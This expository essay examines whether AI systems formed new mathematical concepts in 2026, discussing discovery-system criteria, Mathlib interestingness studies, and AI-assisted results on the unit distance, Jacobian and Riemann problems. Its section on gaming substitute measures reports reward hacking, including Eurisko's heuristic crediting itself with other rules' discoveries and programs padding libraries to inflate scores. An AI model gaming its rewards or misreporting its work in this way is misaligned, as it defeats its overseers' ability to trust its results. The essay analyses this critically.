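The newer systems mostly produce conjectures rather than definitions. *MECA* (2026) presents an agent for constructing well-specified and valuable conjectures. The latest version of Graffiti, a program that makes conjectures about graphs (networks of points and lines), adds graphs chosen to refute its own conjectures, much as Lhuilier did with the picture frame. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026), Barkeshli, Douglas and Freedman discuss Graffiti, FERMAT and several other programs, and propose ten criteria for a system that discovers mathematics by itself.

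The first five criteria concern what the system can produce. It should work in a language that can express new concepts, give proofs that others can verify, recognize when a theorem doesn't follow easily from what it knows, propose and prove theorems, and propose definitions. The next three concern judgment. The system should select a few of its results as discoveries, give reasons for the selection, and produce a research programme as well as individual proofs. The ninth is that there should be independent tests of whether it selected well. The last is that the system should keep making discoveries as it runs in a loop, adding each one to what it knows. In April 2026 Barkeshli and colleagues knew of no system that had done this.

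Barkeshli and colleagues had three language models grade five existing systems on these criteria, and all three graded FERMAT as proposing new definitions. They write that FERMAT scores highest on every criterion, but in their own table Minimo, a program that makes and proves conjectures without defining anything, gets better grades for verifiable proofs. The grades also often differed between models, so they are weak evidence about any of the systems. The grading does suggest that the ninth criterion is hard to meet, since nobody has validated the taste of the models that did it.

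### A proof has a referee and a definition does not

A definition such as "numbers equal to the number of their divisors" can be correct and still lead to no interesting results. People can check a proof as soon as it exists, but they find out whether a definition is interesting only by working with it, which delays verification.

In June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues tested AI systems only on proofs. They had no concrete proposal for measuring whether the systems can produce useful definitions. Each problem already had a human proof of at most eight pages, and at a two-day meeting at least two expert referees graded each of the 39 solutions, mainly for correctness. Referees grading definitions would have no correct answer to compare them with and could only predict what the definitions would be useful for.

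Gangloff (2026), in *What makes a theorem interesting?*, measured how much of that prediction one can make from the text. He used Mathlib, the main library of mathematics written in Lean, whose contributors list a file's main theorems and definitions at the top. They listed 2,735 of 43,306 definitions. He tested how often different scores rank a listed item above an unlisted one from the same field, where guessing would be right half the time.

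| Score based on | Main theorems | Main definitions |
|---|---|---|
| The item itself and what it builds on | 78% | 61% |
| How much later results use it | 58% | 68% |
| A language model's rating | 76% | 55% |

Later use was the best of the three predictors for definitions, but for theorems it added nothing to what the statement and proof already showed. In a further test on Mathlib's history, a definition's form did not predict its later use. Gangloff concludes that theorems are valued for their content and definitions for what they make possible.

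The evidence is limited because contributors often write a file around its main definition, so the listing and the use may have the same cause. The language model was also from 2024 (Qwen2.5-32B), and a current one might do better. Still, Qwen2.5-32B judged theorems fairly well and definitions hardly better than chance, as one would expect if a definition's value is not visible in its text.

The lack of an immediate score for new concepts is a serious problem for reinforcement learning. Lean can score a proof at once, but how to reward a system for creating abstractions is an open research problem, according to Barkeshli and colleagues. Until someone solves it, developers have to use substitute measures that they can compute immediately, and a system trained on a substitute will learn to raise its score without producing better concepts.

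### How a program can game the substitutes

Compression is the substitute with the best argument behind it. Good definitions make mathematics much shorter. Barkeshli and colleagues cite a calculation in which the longest proof in Mathlib grows from about 600 lines to 10¹⁰⁴ when one replaces every definition by what it stands for. Some programs therefore score a new definition by how much it shortens their library:

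utility = length of the library before − length of the definition − length of the library after

If an expression of 12 symbols occurs 30 times, a one-symbol name for it saves 30 × 11 = 330 symbols, minus 12 for the definition. A program that writes its own library can raise this utility by filling the library with copies of a long expression and then naming it. The formula also undervalues new concepts. If nothing in the library uses a concept, naming it shortens nothing, and its utility is minus the length of its definition. Turing's machine, for example, would have scored below zero in 1936 because no earlier proof contained it.

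For theorems, a related measure divides the length of the shortest proof by the length of the statement. It picks out results that are easy to state and hard to prove, and used alone it ranked Mathlib's main theorems correctly in about 69% of pairs. But a program could score very well by correctly stating whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is even or odd. That statement is short, and any known proof of it is an enormous calculation that nobody would want to read.

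Definitions are supposed to be useful for building further work, but a program can easily reuse its own concepts in trivial ways. From "refactorable" it can define "refactorable and even" or "refactorable and greater than 10", and each new definition raises the productivity of the original. Similarly, FERMAT's learned measures scored equality so highly that the program produced many redundant or empty statements about it. In the most striking case, Lenat found that one of Eurisko's new heuristics had reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule made a valuable conjecture. Counting only reuse by other people would prevent most of this, but it would bring back the delay.

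One measure of surprise is how low a probability a language model assigns to a statement. By this measure, random combinations of symbols are the most surprising, and a program can produce them without limit. In Gangloff's data, mathematicians were less likely to single out theorems whose statements had low probability under a general language model. Measures of complexity fail for a similar reason. One that GPT-4o wrote for FERMAT rewarded concepts for long construction histories and many connections, which led FERMAT to produce more and more convoluted objects.

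The remaining option is to have people, or a language model that imitates them, rate the definitions. A system trained on such ratings can learn to make its definitions look like ones that people already admire, for example by giving them impressive names. Gangloff hid the names of theorems from his language models because a name can reveal how well known a result is. Ratings are also least reliable for choosing between nearly identical definitions, where they are needed most. Much of the work on the word "polyhedron" consisted of such choices. When Gangloff mixed theorems with close variants written by a language model, the judge picked the real theorem in 45% of groups, compared with 26% for a random choice. His own measure reached 62%, but mainly because it used the text before the theorem, which the human author had written to lead up to the theorem. Without that text, and with trivial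 variants included, the measure found the real theorem in 33% of groups, compared with 21% for a random choice.

Combining several substitutes makes them harder to game, and a combination predicted mathematicians' choices of theorems better than any single feature did. Another approach is to let the program keep a definition provisionally and test whether it helps with problems the program didn't choose. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest drawing these problems at random from a large class, such as Diophantine equations, which ask for whole-number solutions. The system would have to solve each equation or show that solving it is intrinsically hard. It would keep a definition only if the definition improved its results, so padding the library or naming things cleverly wouldn't help.

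This is probably the best available reward, but it measures a concept's value only by how much it helps with problems people have already stated. Turing's 1936 definition of "procedure" does not solve any particular Diophantine equation. It became essential to the subject in 1970, when Yuri Matiyasevich completed the proof that no procedure can determine, for every such equation, whether it has a solution. A system rewarded this way could have had no reason to keep the definition until then.

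## The unit distance counterexample and other open problems solved in 2026

FERMAT and its predecessors make definitions without a particular problem to solve. The AI systems that made headlines in 2026 were given open problems to solve, so any new concept would have had to appear in a solution. Mathematicians have examined one solution, the unit distance counterexample from May, closely enough to say where its ideas came from.

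### Erdős's question and his grid

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős got more pairs from the grid by picking a longer distance that occurs more often, then shrinking the grid until that distance was one unit.

Two grid points are √*m* apart if the step between them, *a* across and *b* up, satisfies *a*² + *b*² = *m*. Erdős therefore wanted a number *m* that is a sum of two squares in many ways. For *m* = 5 there are 8 such steps, for 65 = 5 × 13 there are 16, and for 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 there are 32. In a large grid of *n* points, nearly every point has 32 others at distance √1,105, which makes almost 16*n* pairs. Multiplying *m* by another new prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 doubles the number of steps.

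But every new prime also makes *m* larger, and the grid has to be more than √*m* wide. With *k* primes, *m* is very roughly *k*^*k*, so *n* has to be about that large too, while the number of steps is about 2^*k*. If *n* = *k*^*k*, then 2^*k* = *n*^(log 2/log *k*), and log *k* is close to log log *n*. For some constant *c*, the grid therefore gives about

*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

pairs. As *n* increases, the extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero, though very slowly. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, so that the exponent always tends to 1. In 1995 he offered $500 for a proof or a disproof. The best upper limit anyone has proved is a constant times *n*^(4/3), and it dates from 1984.

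### Numbers of length one in larger and larger systems

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased general-purpose model had refuted the unit distance conjecture while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems. For infinitely many *n*, the model's proof gives a set of *n* points with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs at distance 1, where δ is a fixed positive number. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, by nine mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), gives a shorter version of the proof.

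We can treat each grid point as a complex number *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Mathematicians call these numbers Gaussian integers when *a* and *b* are whole numbers. Among the Gaussian integers, 5 is not prime, because it factors into (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing the first factor by the second gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has length one because 3² + 4² = 5². Adding a number of length one to any point moves the point by one unit. To get many unit distances, we therefore need many numbers of length one and a finite set of points where adding one of these numbers to a point usually gives another point in the set.

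The proof uses larger number systems to find them. Including √2, for example, gives numbers *x* + *y*√2, where *x* and *y* are Gaussian integers. Every circle around zero contains infinitely many of these numbers, because the powers of √2 − 1, which is about 0.41, get arbitrarily close to zero. But each number has a second version, with −√2 in place of √2. The second version of √2 − 1 is about −2.41, and its powers grow in absolute value. Only finitely many numbers have both versions inside a given circle.

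In a system where each number has *f* versions, we can take every number whose versions all lie inside a certain circle and plot only its first version in the plane. The proof uses systems in which, if one version of a number has length one, all its versions do. Adding such a number to another moves every version of the other number by one unit. If those versions all lie at least one unit inside the circle, the first version of the sum is also one of the plotted points.

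Suppose this gives at most *A*^*f* points and about (*AB*)^*f* pairs, where *A* and *B* stay the same as *f* increases. If *B* is greater than 1, the conjecture is false, because (*AB*)^*f* = (*A*^*f*)^(1 + δ) with δ = log *B*/log *A*. For example, if *A* = 1,000 and *B* = 2, δ is about 0.1 for every *f*.

To make *B* greater than 1, Alon and colleagues use the prime 101, which splits into *f* pairs of factors in each of their systems. They choose *k* factors from each pair, allowing repeats, which can be done in *k* + 1 ways, so there are (*k* + 1)^*f* combinations. Ordinary factorization can fail in larger systems, so mathematicians use ideals, which behave like factors but need not be numbers. Some of the combinations therefore don't correspond to any number. Ideals fall into classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class always corresponds to a number. If there are *h* classes,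 some class must contain at least (*k* + 1)^*f*/*h* of the combinations. Dividing each combination in that class by the same one gives that many numbers. Dividing each of these numbers by its mirror image, which has −*i* in place of *i*, gives that many different numbers of length one.

This works only if *h* doesn't grow too fast with *f*. In the 1960s Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich found how to build infinite towers of number systems in which *h* stays below *C*^*f* for a fixed *C*. The symmetries of a tower form a group, and the tower is infinite if the group's number of relations is at most a quarter of the square of its number of generators. The example Alon and colleagues give has 5 generators and at most 6 relations, just under the limit of 25/4. One of the relations makes 101 split in every system of the tower. A large enough *k* then outweighs all the losses, but it also puts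 huge powers of 101 into the denominators. This makes *A* enormous, so δ is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸.

### Known parts and a new way of joining them

Mathematicians had used almost every part of this proof before. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had sorted ideals into classes in a similar way, Hendrik Lenstra had built error-correcting codes from infinite towers, and Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had made chosen primes split all the way up a tower. Others had counted numbers of length one within a single number system. The new part was counting them while *f* increases. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, points out that the model enlarged the number system while keeping the same primes, whereas Erdős had added primes within a fixed system.

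Will Sawin, another of the nine, explains why people would have missed this. If we keep any one system and add more primes, as Erdős did, we get his bound again. Nothing suggests that a sequence of systems would do better. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from systems with a limited number of versions and made no progress. He had thought of letting the number grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic".

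The proof therefore recombines known tools and extends Erdős's grid without defining a new kind of object. Erdős posed the problem and the tools came from the literature, but the model chose which approach to take. In the reasoning that OpenAI released, it tried ideas from many fields, mostly in search of a counterexample, before concluding that "Number fields deserve a closer look." People at OpenAI ran the model, checked the proof and chose which result to announce. Melanie Matchett Wood, who also worked on the shorter version, warns that one success doesn't show how often AI systems present incorrect proofs as correct.

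A second system has since found much the same combination. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a group of agents running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. After fifteen rounds of exploration, the agents produced a 22-page draft with the same central structure as OpenAI's proof. The people who ran them already knew that the conjecture was false, so the result is weaker evidence than a first discovery. Still, it suggests that any system trained on the literature and given enough attempts could have found the combination.

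Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and another of the nine, suggests a way to measure how hard such a combination is to find. His measure uses the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct the proof. If the hints take *k* bits and the expert then needs time *t*, the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, because someone without the hints would have to try every possibility. Twenty bits mean about a million attempts. The hint "look for a counterexample" takes one bit, though Gowers would count it as more because hardly anyone expected the conjecture to be false. Further hints would be to generalize the grid, and to try a sequence of systems while using only small primes. He guesses that the full set of hints is fairly short.

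This measure helps explain why AI systems could recombine known ideas first. "Look it up" is enough of a hint for an idea that is already in the literature, but the hint for a concept that nobody has defined has to contain the definition or something close to it, and each extra bit in the hint doubles the search. On this view, forming a concept is the same kind of task for a machine as recombination, but it can take much more searching. Gowers expects any remaining human advantage to be a matter of degree.

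### What people did with the counterexample

Human mathematicians improved the proof almost immediately. The model had used many primes once each, which required a delicate balance between the number of primes and the size of the systems. Sawin saw that using a single prime many times was enough. In *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem*, Sawin (2026) then tightened every step and reached *n*^1.014 pairs. His main changes were to allow more kinds of lattices, count fewer classes, and let the primes split less completely, which makes suitable towers easier to find. The exponent is still far from the upper bound of 4/3. Others also worked on the exponent, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites a public discussion of the best value that began the day after OpenAI's announcement.

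According to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, people adapted the technique to disprove a second major conjecture one week later. This was almost certainly the sum-product conjecture, which Bloom, Sawin, Schildkraut and Zhelezov refuted at the end of May in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026). Erdős and Endre Szemerédi had conjectured that if you add and multiply the pairs in any set of *n* numbers, the number of different sums or the number of different products, or both, will be close to *n*². For example, the numbers from 1 to 10 have only 19 different sums but many more products, while ten successive powers of 2 have only 19 different products but 55 sums.

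In July an agent running on GPT-5.5 Pro also disproved this conjecture, as described in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026). The human author checked the proofs, using the same family of models to help understand them. But the human disproof was already public by then, so the first transfer is better evidence that people could learn something general from the model's proof.

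Sawin found serious obstacles to extending the method to two related problems, finding the fewest different distances that *n* points can have and the most unit distances possible in three-dimensional space. In the first problem, a small prime *p* helps only by a factor of about 1 + 1/*p*, and making enough primes meet the required conditions loses much more than this. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on Erdős's problems, adds that the counterexample gives geometers no powerful new tool, whereas a proof of the conjecture probably would have.

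The work that followed the unit distance counterexample is fairly good evidence of a new technique but poor evidence of a new concept. People learned to look for counterexamples in number systems of increasing size, and this worked at least once outside the original problem. But they still ask the same questions about distances in the same terms.

### Two other results from 2026

In spring 2026 Liam Price, an amateur mathematician, gave GPT-5.4 Pro another Erdős problem, about sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that people had worked on it for sixty years, starting from Erdős's probabilistic description. The model took a different route and needed less than a page. Describing a problem differently is closer to reframing than adding another tool is, but the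 question and what counted as an answer stayed the same.

The Jacobian counterexample of July shows more clearly how an AI result can lead people to a concept, because AI supplied the example and people then found the idea that explains and generalizes it. The Jacobian conjecture, open since 1939, concerns maps that move points according to polynomial formulas. It says that if such a map stretches volume by the same nonzero factor everywhere, another polynomial map can undo it. On 19 July Levent Alpöge announced a three-dimensional map, found with Claude Fable 5, that meets this condition but that no polynomial map undoes. The example can be checked with a short calculation, but a brute-force search was very unlikely to find one. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) reports an analysis by Tao showing that a general map of this degree has 360 adjustable numbers and has to satisfy 1,329 equations.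 Even specialists could not see where the example came from. In *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026), van den Essen, who had worked on the problem since 1985, looked for a way to find one without AI. By 23 July David Speyer had explained the example geometrically, as a map that sweeps along the tangent lines of a curve. Several tangents can pass through one point, so several starting points can end up in the same place. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) then extended Speyer's idea to every higher dimension, with Claude's help on the proofs.

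### Original ideas or a new theory

A month before the unit distance proof, the former research mathematician David Bessis wrote about AI and mathematics in *The fall of the theorem economy* (21 April 2026). Bessis (2026) argues that proving theorems was never the hard part of his work. For his second-best theorem, the hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding a framework in which he could easily state it. Once he had the right definitions, the theorem took only a few pages. He later used one of these definitions to settle a well-known conjecture, and that proof made his reputation. In his view, mathematicians reward theorems and give almost no credit for definitions, although the real product of mathematicians is understanding.

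In May, Shankar concluded from the unit distance proof that AI models "are capable of having original ingenious ideas" and of carrying them out. In August, *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, seemed to take the opposite view. It says no AI has yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem, and that current systems are very good at recombining ideas but weak at building sustained theory.

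Shankar's view and the essay's are closer than they seem. The essay describes choosing the right direction and recognizing an unexpected connection as forms of creativity, and Shankar admired both. He doesn't claim the model built a theory. The proof supports both views, because fixing the primes and enlarging the system was an original idea that required no new theory.

The disagreement about the future is more serious. François Charton, an engineer at the mathematical AI company AxiomMath, told Physics World in May that theory building was "completely out of reach right now" and that people would probably keep doing it for some time. Gowers guessed in the same month that AI would soon be very good at building theories, forming definitions and asking interesting questions. The August essay also predicted that this would happen sooner rather than later.

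Recombination also makes it harder to judge how much credit a model deserves. Wood noted that OpenAI's unit distance paper left out closely related earlier work. When the company published ten more results on 1 August, experts told Scientific American that two of them, among the most exciting, used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. A reader who doesn't know those papers may mistake a borrowed idea for a new one, so early impressions of originality need checking against the literature.

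### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published far more results from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports 722 manuscripts in 372 families. A family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs, so the number of families better indicates how many separate discoveries OpenAI claims. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují*, which draws on The New York Times, reports 377 results in about seven hundred files, presumably a slightly different count of the same discoveries. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

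OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so there was roughly one family for every eleven problems. OpenAI chose what to publish and one family can cover several problems, so this ratio isn't a success rate. An average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports the company's claim that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. It also reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Scientific American that people should treat this claim as unverified until they can use the model themselves. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs.

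The claims are impressive as solutions to stated problems. They include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Another claim is a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University said this result would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", Roberts reports in *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’*.

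No expert appears to have credited any of the manuscripts with a new definition or theory. This is weak evidence that there is none, because few people can have read more than a handful of them. The test was also a poor way to look for new definitions or theories. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi, 2026) quotes an instruction to resolve each problem and present a full solution even if the problem was "open". Under that instruction, a new definition is useful only if it helps to finish the proof, and there is no reason to explain the definition or develop it further.

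The way AI proofs are written makes new concepts in them harder to find. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Lean can confirm that such a proof is correct, but readers who can't follow it won't learn which of its definitions would be useful elsewhere.

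Some mathematicians think the effort has the wrong goal. In September, twenty-five of them wrote that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and that producing answers ever faster could destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop (Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*). Two days after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, whose members avoid AI in their research, rejected OpenAI's claim that it advances mathematics (The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’*). In *Math 2.0*, a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, Tao (2026) also criticized an excessive emphasis on automated problem solving, but he wants to use AI to sustain mathematical understanding rather than keep AI out of mathematics.

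The Jacobian case supports Tao's approach, since people found the idea behind a machine's example in four days and then used AI to develop it. But they had only one short formula to explain, and thousands of mathematicians wanted to know where it came from, whereas the October release contained 372 families at once.

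## The Riemann hypothesis proof and whether it contains new concepts

The Riemann hypothesis is a better test of whether AI can form new concepts than most of the problems AI systems solved in 2026, because a leading mathematician had said beforehand what a solution would take. In his March interview with Patel, which the newsletter Understanding AI quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. Alpöge released his proof eight months later. Creating a new type of mathematics would mean forming new concepts, but a new connection can come from recombining existing ones, so the proof could match Tao's prediction without containing a new concept.

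### What the hypothesis states

Primes become rarer as numbers get larger. Gauss noticed that near a large number *n*, roughly one number in log *n* is prime. His method estimates 78,627 primes up to a million, while the true count is 78,498 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). The Riemann hypothesis limits how large this error can become.

In 1859 Riemann related the error to the zeta function:

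ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

The same function equals a product with one factor for each prime, so it contains information about primes. Riemann extended it to complex numbers and found that each point *s* where the function is zero adds a wave to the count of primes. The wave's height at *x* is very roughly *x*^β, where β is the real part of *s*.

Apart from harmless zeros at the negative even numbers, the zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1. The hypothesis is that both real parts are always 1/2, which keeps the error close to √*x*. For primes up to a trillion, √*x* is a million. If one pair had real parts 1/4 and 3/4, the error could grow like *x*^(3/4), which is a billion for the same *x*. The generalized hypothesis extends this to Dirichlet L-functions, which describe the primes in sequences such as 7, 17, 27, 37 and so on.

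### Seventeen million lines of Lean

On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note and a Lean archive of 175,187 files, with about 17 million lines and almost no comments. Many people repeated his claim that a written version would be more than 250,000 pages long. On 23 November he said he had meant it as a joke, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* reports that he also called the Lean code "full of garbage obviously, but compiles". So neither the page count nor the line count is good evidence of how long the argument has to be.

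The communities that develop Lean and its library, Mathlib, expressed "full confidence" in the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They applied four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had proposed eight days earlier. First, the formal statement had to match what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis, and it does, because Alpöge used the version that experts had already vetted for Mathlib. Second, dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Third, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement. Fourth, several programs checked the logic of every step.

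Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that it helps to use several versions of Lean's checker because they are written in different languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, also confirmed that the proof rests only on Lean's three standard axioms, so nobody had added an unproved assumption.

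An error is therefore very unlikely, but these checks don't explain the proof. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 22 November nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, at least two years of scrutiny and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

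On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft of an attempted proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, a year earlier than planned. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that within about eight hours, several people had told Vakil about problems that AI models had helped them find. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready. If someone can repair it, mathematicians could compare the concepts Masullo needed with those in Alpöge's proof.

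### How divisibility limits the number of primes

Alpöge says his proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on curves over finite number systems. For these curves, the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis limits how many points a curve can have, and mathematicians proved it long ago. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes several times at every point, much as (*x* − 2)³ vanishes three times at 2. If a polynomial of degree 12 vanishes three times at each point, there can be at most four points. For a given degree, the more times the polynomial vanishes at each point, the fewer points there can be.

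For whole numbers, the closest equivalent of vanishing at a prime *p* is being divisible by *p*. A nineteenth-century argument uses divisibility to limit how many primes a range can contain. There are 184,756 ways to choose 10 things from 20. This number is less than 4¹⁰ (1,048,576) and is divisible by 11, 13, 17 and 19, the primes between 10 and 20, so the product of those primes is also less than 4¹⁰. The same reasoning works for any *n* in place of 10, so there can't be too many primes between *n* and 2*n*.

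This limit is much too loose to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Following Stepanov's method, one could try to tighten it by making each prime divide the number many times, but numbers that are both small enough and divisible enough are hard to find. The new proof constructs objects whose high divisibility conflicts with a limit on their size, according to the summary of Rubinstein's work in Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

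The construction uses theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another with a different group of symmetries. Alpöge writes that he guided the work towards a chain of these lifts, each meant to imitate one more degree of multiplicity. He credits Claude with the length of the chain, which is about √*X* for a sum over the primes up to *X*, or about a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million.

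*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the rest of the argument. The proof uses the chain and other tools to show that the weighted count of primes never exceeds its expected value by much more than √*x* in certain long ranges. A zero with a real part above 1/2 would push the count over this limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero. Zeros come in pairs whose real parts add up to 1, so none can have a real part below 1/2 either. Almost all the difficulty is in proving the limit, and the steps after it are well understood.

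### Who contributed what

Alpöge chose the problem, which he had planned to work on since he was a student, and supplied the starting point. His timeline begins on 6 October with an argument OpenAI released that day, which he recognized as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity. A machine's proof was thus useful beyond its original problem because a person saw its resemblance to a known method. On 15 November he and Claude combined several methods to make the main breakthrough, and they reached the generalized hypothesis a day later, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

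Alpöge says Claude far outpaced him near the end, and that he has little mastery of some of the theory it used. The only account of the collaboration is his, and he works for Anthropic, which makes Claude. Maier notes that the announcement came a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut, though Alpöge denies that the debut influenced the timing.

Some evidence suggests that his guidance mattered. When Anthropic earlier asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, Claude produced only a partial result, which extended mathematicians' existing ideas. But the later attempt could also draw on OpenAI's October argument, so his guidance may not explain the whole difference.

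### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Volunteers could remove only about 8% of the code by deleting unused parts, according to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*. They found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of the code. The rest builds the tools that argument needs, many of them established theories that Mathlib did not yet contain.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two versions of the proof, one of about 76,000 lines and a more readable one of about 300,000. They first replaced defined terms with their definitions, which gave a long, flat proof. They then simplified it and organized the result into definitions again. Some parts needed new arguments, for example to remove everything to do with Vandiver's conjecture, an unproved claim about primes. Claude wrote all the code and documentation, while people gave directions and suggestions. Rubinstein checked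 the shorter version and found no errors.

A proof in ordinary mathematical language is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft of 22 November, written with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long. It derives the hypothesis from thirteen statements in classical terms, none of which it fully proves. Two other accounts are 1,687 and 1,155 pages long. AI did much of the work on these as well. Root.cz reported on 1 December that no independent person had fully reviewed them.

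### New concepts, recombination or sheer computation

The proof came much sooner than people expected. Tao had recently speculated that one might come in 2050, and a week before the announcement, forecasters on Metaculus expected one around 2035. If they gave late dates because they thought a proof would first require a new theory, either the machine formed the concepts for that theory or the proof didn't need them.

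Pagel thinks the 17 million lines almost certainly contain new connections between branches of mathematics, or even new techniques, though nobody knows where. The best candidate for a new concept so far is the idea that a chain of theta lifts can replace multiplicity, a notion that Stepanov's method depends on and that whole numbers seemed to lack. Finding this replacement is close to finding the right definition. But Alpöge already knew he needed a replacement for multiplicity, and mathematicians have used theta lifts for decades. The step he credits to Claude lets the chain grow with the problem, much as the unit distance construction depended on number systems of increasing size.

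There is better evidence that the proof is a very long recombination of existing ideas. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appeared to use the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of conjectured and proved links between number theory and symmetry. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thought it drew on most of the number theory of the past fifty years. Both were early impressions. Rubinstein's thirteen statements are in classical terms too, but this is weaker evidence because one can write out any new definition in older words.

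With the shorter code, mathematicians could look for new concepts systematically. They could list the definitions in it that have no counterpart in the literature, replace each one with its full expansion, and measure how much longer the proof becomes. If the length hardly changes, the definition was only a convenient label. A definition that greatly shortens the proof would be a serious candidate for a new concept, and they could then test whether it helps with other problems. If they found no such definition, they would naturally conclude that the proof recombines existing concepts.

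There are some signs that the method is useful elsewhere. On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced that it had extended the method to the zeta functions of two families of number systems. A check the next day confirmed that the Lean code compiles, but the code assumes three results from the literature, and people still have to verify that these are stated correctly. These zeta functions are closely related to Riemann's, so using the method in another part of mathematics would be much stronger evidence of a new concept.

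Computation may also have replaced concepts that people would have needed. Such a proof should remain long however people rewrite it. The standard example is the proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a computer that checked nearly two thousand cases. Others later reduced these to 633, but nobody has found a proof short enough to check by hand. The Riemann proof, by contrast, became about 230 times shorter in five days, so most of its original length was unnecessary.

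Claude may still have used computation in place of new concepts when searching for the proof. It could work out the consequences of many combinations of known theories, including bad ones that a person with a better concept would have skipped. Mathematicians can't tell from the finished proof whether this happened, and would need records of the failed attempts to find out. So far, the evidence favours the view that the proof recombines known theories, though one of its ideas may turn out to count as a new concept.

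### The Navier–Stokes results

The source of the strategy is easier to identify in the year's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The open question was whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that become infinite in a finite time. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published such breakdowns for several related equations, with a smooth outside force acting on the fluid. On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution for Navier–Stokes itself. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) starts from the arguments about credit that followed. Buckmaster credited the basic idea behind his and Alpöge's work to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years constructing breakdowns with rougher forces. He said the two had also opened the route that OpenAI took, though he had not seen OpenAI's proof.

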